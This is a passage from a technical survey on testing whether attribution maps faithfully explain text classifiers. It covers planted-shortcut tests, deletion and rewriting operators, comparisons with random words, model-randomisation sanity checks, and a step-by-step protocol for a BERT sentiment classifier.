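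The best method may also change with the model. *XAI-Units* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to respond to a trigger token and compared five methods. Removing tokens and Shapley sampling, which both rerun the model on altered text, did best. Models also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Bastings and colleagues cite work showing that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review when it states a rating such as "7 / 10". In one example from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), the highest-scoring token in a negative review was the "10" in "Rating: 4/10".

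### Deleted words and rewritten words

A planted shortcut tests an attribution method on a specially trained model. To test highlights on the classifier in use, most researchers still delete the highlighted words and measure how much the output changes. But the output may change only because the shortened text is unlike the text the classifier was trained on. Masking the words instead can give a different result, so *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only under identical changes to the text.

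Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested whether altered texts were out of distribution for a model. They computed the probability the model assigned to each of 200 original texts, and counted an altered text as out of distribution if it was less likely than 99% of them. They did this with two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. One was fine-tuned for the task, and the other was a general instruction-following model given the task as a prompt.

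For each text, they changed 10% to 50% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones. They tried erasing the tokens, masking them, and having a second language model, the editor, rewrite them. The table gives the share of altered SST-2 texts that were out of distribution. Each range covers six attribution methods and, for rewriting, three editors.

| Change to the highlighted tokens | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
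|---|---|---|
| Erase | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Replace with a mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Replace with an "unknown word" token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |
| Rewrite with an editor | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |

For the instruction-tuned model, nearly every masked text was unlike normal text, while most rewritten texts were not. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the low figures for the fine-tuned model to mean that it tolerates damaged text. They also note that fine-tuning reduces the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise odd text, so the low figures could instead mean that the detector had stopped working. Their other result supports the first reading. Erasing, masking and rewriting all ranked the attribution methods in much the same order on the fine-tuned model, whereas only the three editors gave similar rankings on the instruction-tuned model.

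Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also used the editors for a different test of faithfulness. They trained the editors to fill masked gaps so that the finished text fits a given label. They masked the 10% of tokens that the map scored highest, had the editor fill the gaps to fit the classifier's second most likely label, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. If it didn't, they masked another 10%, up to half the text. A more faithful map should change more predictions. The table gives the percentage of 200 texts whose prediction changed with the smallest editor.

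| Tokens chosen by | Fine-tuned: SST-2 / IMDB / AG News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 / IMDB / AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 66.5 / 75.5 / 22.0 | 34.0 / 37.0 / 12.0 |
| Gradient times input | 32.0 / 54.5 / 21.5 | 27.0 / 38.5 / 18.5 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 56.5 / 59.0 / 24.5 | 29.5 / 29.5 / 17.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.5 / 33.5 / 16.5 | 23.5 / 37.0 / 17.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 22.0 / 30.5 / 18.0 | 28.0 / 34.0 / 17.5 |
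| Random | 22.5 / 33.5 / 18.5 | 21.0 / 30.0 / 20.5 |

The gradient norm again did best on the fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, which agrees with the planted-shortcut results for BERT. Its lead was much smaller on the instruction-tuned model, and on that model's news predictions no method beat random choice. With 200 texts, each percentage has a sampling error of about three percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Integrated gradients used only five interpolation points and a zero baseline, so this was a poor test of the method.

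Rewriting avoids strange inputs, but again makes it unclear what the test measures. An editor can reverse a review most easily where a strong opinion fits, such as in place of an adjective, even if the original adjective contributed little. The test therefore comes closer to measuring sensitivity, which favours the gradient norm. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may learn to exploit the classifier's own shortcuts.

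### Comparing a highlight with random words

Random choice changed a third of the fine-tuned model's IMDB predictions, so a score means little until we know what random words would achieve. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make this comparison for every text. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, change the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with the full text − score with empty input)

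They then repeat this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that the highlight beats. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If that is higher than the retention of 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%.

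The same comparison gives a p-value, the chance of doing this well with a random selection:

p = (1 + number of random selections that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

For a win rate of 92%, this is 5/51, or 0.098. A highlight that looks this good on one sentence still misses the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence has to come from many texts.

Basu and Chakraborty tested averaged attention weights and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using up to 500 texts for each of four English tasks. They changed the other tokens either by deletion or by retrieval infill, which replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset after filtering out words that would reveal the label.

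How attention compares with gradients can depend on whether the test uses deletion or infill. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and gradients had 83.7%. Under infill, gradients stayed at 83.4% but attention fell to 42.6%. A researcher who used only deletion would have called both maps faithful and slightly preferred attention.

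Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate of 55% as the start of positive evidence. Changing the operator moved attention across that threshold in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. Deletion usually gave higher win rates than infill on short texts. On IMDB, infill gave higher rates for four of the seven models, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review. Masking was worse than either. On GPT-2, it lowered attention's win rate on SST-2 from 59.8% to about 13%.

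Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English results were below 50%, meaning the highlighted tokens did worse than random ones. Fourteen of the 18 were gradient maps. In some SST-2 sentences, the gradient map highlighted "a" but not the adjectives. However, the confidence intervals extend roughly five points each way, and only nine of the 18 results were below 45%, so perhaps only those nine can fairly be called worse than random.

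Some of the models could also barely do the task. In a separate experiment with three versions of the sentence-pair prompt, GPT-2 was right between 31% and 34% of the time, which is about chance for three classes. Its gradient win rate was 14.7%, 24.0% or 68.6%, depending on the wording. A map can be faithful to a model that guesses, but these figures are little evidence about maps of a working classifier.

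The results in other languages varied just as widely. Under deletion, attention's scores ranged from 15.8% for GPT-2 in French to 82.7% for Qwen 2.5 in German. Basu and Chakraborty don't rank the languages, because the datasets differ too. When they used English reviews translated into French instead, GPT-2 scored 37.6%.

On BERT, they measured the share of texts whose highlight significantly beat random selection. For IMDB this was 57.4% with gradients, 33.2% with attention, and 0% with both LIME and integrated gradients. For SST-2 it was 11.4% with LIME and 0% with the other three. The zeros may understate how often highlights beat random selection. They used 100 random selections for BERT, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If their correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts, no highlight can count as significant unless at least 50 do, so the reported share could be 0%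 even if nearly 10% of highlights beat every random selection.

Basu and Chakraborty found that, on sentence pairs, a highlight's win rate did not correlate with its overlap with words that people had marked as important. A map that overlaps more with those words may therefore do no better on this test.

### Randomising the model

The tests so far change the text, but in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model, using image classifiers. One check replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If a map stays the same in either check, it can't be explaining what the original network learned.

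When the model's weights were randomised, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, hardly changed, and neither did the maps from its combination with Grad-CAM. Gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of weights were randomised, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But the signs were scrambled, and the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

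*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Failing them may not prove that a method is unfaithful either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed.

Two studies of text reached opposite conclusions. In one, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised the layers of a BERT sentiment classifier from the top down. The median similarity between the integrated-gradient maps before and after was near zero as soon as the first layer was random. They explain that a text map sums the scores of all the numbers in an embedding, so the input's pattern largely cancels out, whereas it remains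 visible in an image map.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared the top 25% of tokens from different classifiers, using four BERT-like encoders on four datasets. They measured overlap as Górski and colleagues did for legal texts, which gives about 14% for two random selections. With gradient norms, the top tokens from a trained classifier overlapped by 69% with those from a classifier with random final layers, and by 68% with those from a second trained classifier that differed only in the starting values of those layers. For integrated gradients, the figures were 50% and 56%, respectively. Only KernelSHAP gave a clearly lower overlap for the classifier with random layers, at 29%, than for the second trained classifier, at 65%.

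The two results can be reconciled. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers above the pretrained encoder and reduced every gradient-based score to an unsigned length, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept the signs. Suppose a map gives three words scores of 3, −2 and 0, and random final layers turn these into −3, 2 and 0. The signed similarity is −1, but the words rank the same if we ignore sign. If random layers reverse the signs about half the time, the median similarity will be near zero even though the same words still have the largest scores, ignoring sign. Random final layers may therefore change whether words count for or against a class more than they change which words the encoder responds to.

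The choice of measure can also mislead in the other direction. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image model's own maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches fell almost to chance.

Zafar and colleagues also found that highlights beat random words in a deletion test on the untrained classifier. They count this as a failure, but it could equally be a success, because a classifier with random final layers still computes its answer from the words, and a faithful map should highlight the ones it uses. Either way, the result means that a good deletion score isn't evidence that a map shows anything learned from the task.

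### A protocol for one classifier

Suppose a developer has a BERT classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, and wants to know whether to trust its highlights. Before looking at any map, the developer chooses an output to explain and a baseline. The positive logit minus the negative logit works well as the output because it removes whatever the classes share. For the baseline, the developer can replace every word with the mask token, since zero and padding baselines did poorly on BERT.

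Next, the developer computes the gradient norm and signed integrated gradients from the mask baseline on 500 reviews the classifier hasn't seen. The integrated gradients need enough points for their total to closely match the difference between the classifier's output on the review and on the baseline. Two random selections of 20% of the words would overlap by about 11%, so an overlap near that level means the two scores have little in common. A low overlap isn't necessarily an error, because the gradient norm measures sensitivity and integrated gradients measure contribution.

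The third step is to plant a shortcut. The developer adds 20% more examples containing an ordered pair of new tokens and trains a second classifier on the enlarged data. The second classifier should be as accurate as the first on ordinary reviews and close to 100% accurate on reviews with the shortcut, where the first should be at 50%. The developer then counts how often each scoring method ranks both tokens highest. A second version, in which the shortcut matches the label in only 80% of the planted examples, tests whether the methods can also detect a less obvious shortcut. A third version, with one token per class, tests whether the scores have the right sign. The token for positive reviews should score above zero and the token for negative reviews below zero.

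The fourth step returns to the original classifier and compares its highlights with random words. For each review, the developer keeps the top 20% of words by each score, ranking the signed score by support for the predicted class, and changes the rest, once by deletion and once by infill. With 100 random selections per review, which are used for both scores, this takes about 100,000 runs of the classifier. A second comparison with random content words is also useful, because a map can beat ordinary random words just by avoiding "the" and "of". An outside auditor without the training data has to skip the planted-shortcut test, but this step should still expose a model whose gradients someone has manipulated to highlight stop words.

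Finally, the developer randomises the last layers, then the whole network, and compares the maps by signed correlation and by the overlap of their top words.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Neither score finds the planted tokens | The maps can miss even an obvious rule in this kind of model |
| The norm finds them but the signed score doesn't | The norm can locate important words, but the developer must edit them to learn their direction |
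| Both scores find the strict rule and miss the 80% rule | A real shortcut could escape both maps |
| Highlights beat random words under both operators | The highlighted words support the prediction more than chance would explain |
| Highlights win under only one operator | The result may come from how the test damages the text, so the question stays open |
| Highlights beat random words but not random content words | The map may only separate content words from function words |
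| The top words stay the same when the whole network is random | The map reflects the text or the network's design, not what the classifier learned |

These results are averages over many reviews, so a map can pass every step and still be wrong about a particular one. If the map highlights "dull" in a review that matters, the developer should try several other adjectives in its place and rerun the classifier with each.
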